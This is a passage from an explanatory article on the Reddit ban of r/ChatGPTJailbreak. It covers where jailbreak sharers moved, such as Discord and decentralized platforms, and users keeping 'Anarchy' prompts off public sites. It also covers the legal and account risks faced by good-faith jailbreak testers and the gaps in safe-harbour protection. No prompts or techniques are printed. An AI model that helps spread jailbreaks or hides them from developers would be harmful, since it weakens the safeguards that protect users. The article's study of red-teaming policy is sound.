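Some posts also do harm just by being online. When Reddit removed the fake bikini image that WIRED had found, it helped the woman in the picture, regardless of what happened to the technique used to make it.

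Critics reply that a ban hides weaknesses without fixing them. RoboRhythms' *r/ChatGPTJailbreak Banned After Rule 8 Enforcement* argues that the forum informally stress-tested AI safeguards, and that private groups have fewer people to challenge bad ideas. The article is an opinion piece and offers no data on this. But developers do learn about new jailbreaks from public posts, which is why the users behind the "Anarchy" prompts asked each other to keep them off public platforms.

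How much visibility developers lose depends on where people go. PiunikaWeb reported that displaced members were filling Discord servers and that some were moving their prompts to decentralized platforms, where no single company can remove them. Researchers can still watch Discord's public servers, but closed groups would be much harder to follow.

Neither PiunikaWeb nor RoboRhythms measured the effect of the ban. The Claude forum's traffic in November 2026 shows that interest in jailbreaking continued on Reddit. But weekly visits aren't comparable with the banned forum's membership, which built up over years and included people who never came back.

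A useful study would track the banned forum's active accounts to see how many kept sharing jailbreaks elsewhere. It would also have to measure how many casual readers followed them there, and whether developers took longer to fix new jailbreaks after the ban. Shen and colleagues' method of grouping similar prompts could help with part of this.

### What testers risk

People who test a model in good faith usually have to break its developer's rules, because they test it by asking for prohibited content. Many companies offer security researchers a safe harbour, a promise not to punish people who follow the rules of a reporting programme. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that this promise may not protect jailbreak testers when the programme excludes jailbreaks.

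The most likely penalty is losing an account, which can be serious for a researcher whose other work depends on the same service. The conflict is especially clear for Grok, which is built into X. SpaceXAI invites emails about problems with its models, but X's terms forbid the kind of prompting that people would often need to find those problems.

Whether a test breaks the law depends on the country and on what the tester does. Breaking a company's terms isn't automatically a crime. Asking a chatbot a forbidden question from one's own account is very different from using its answer to break into someone else's computer. Some outputs, such as sexual images of children, can be illegal in themselves, and good intentions may not be a defence.

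Testers who sign a secrecy agreement could also be sued for breach of contract if they later publish. Developers could remove much of the legal uncertainty by extending their safe harbour to jailbreak tests that follow published rules, even if they don't pay for the results. Without such a promise, a tester who posts a guide anonymously may be in less legal danger than one who reports the same jailbreak to the developer under their own name.
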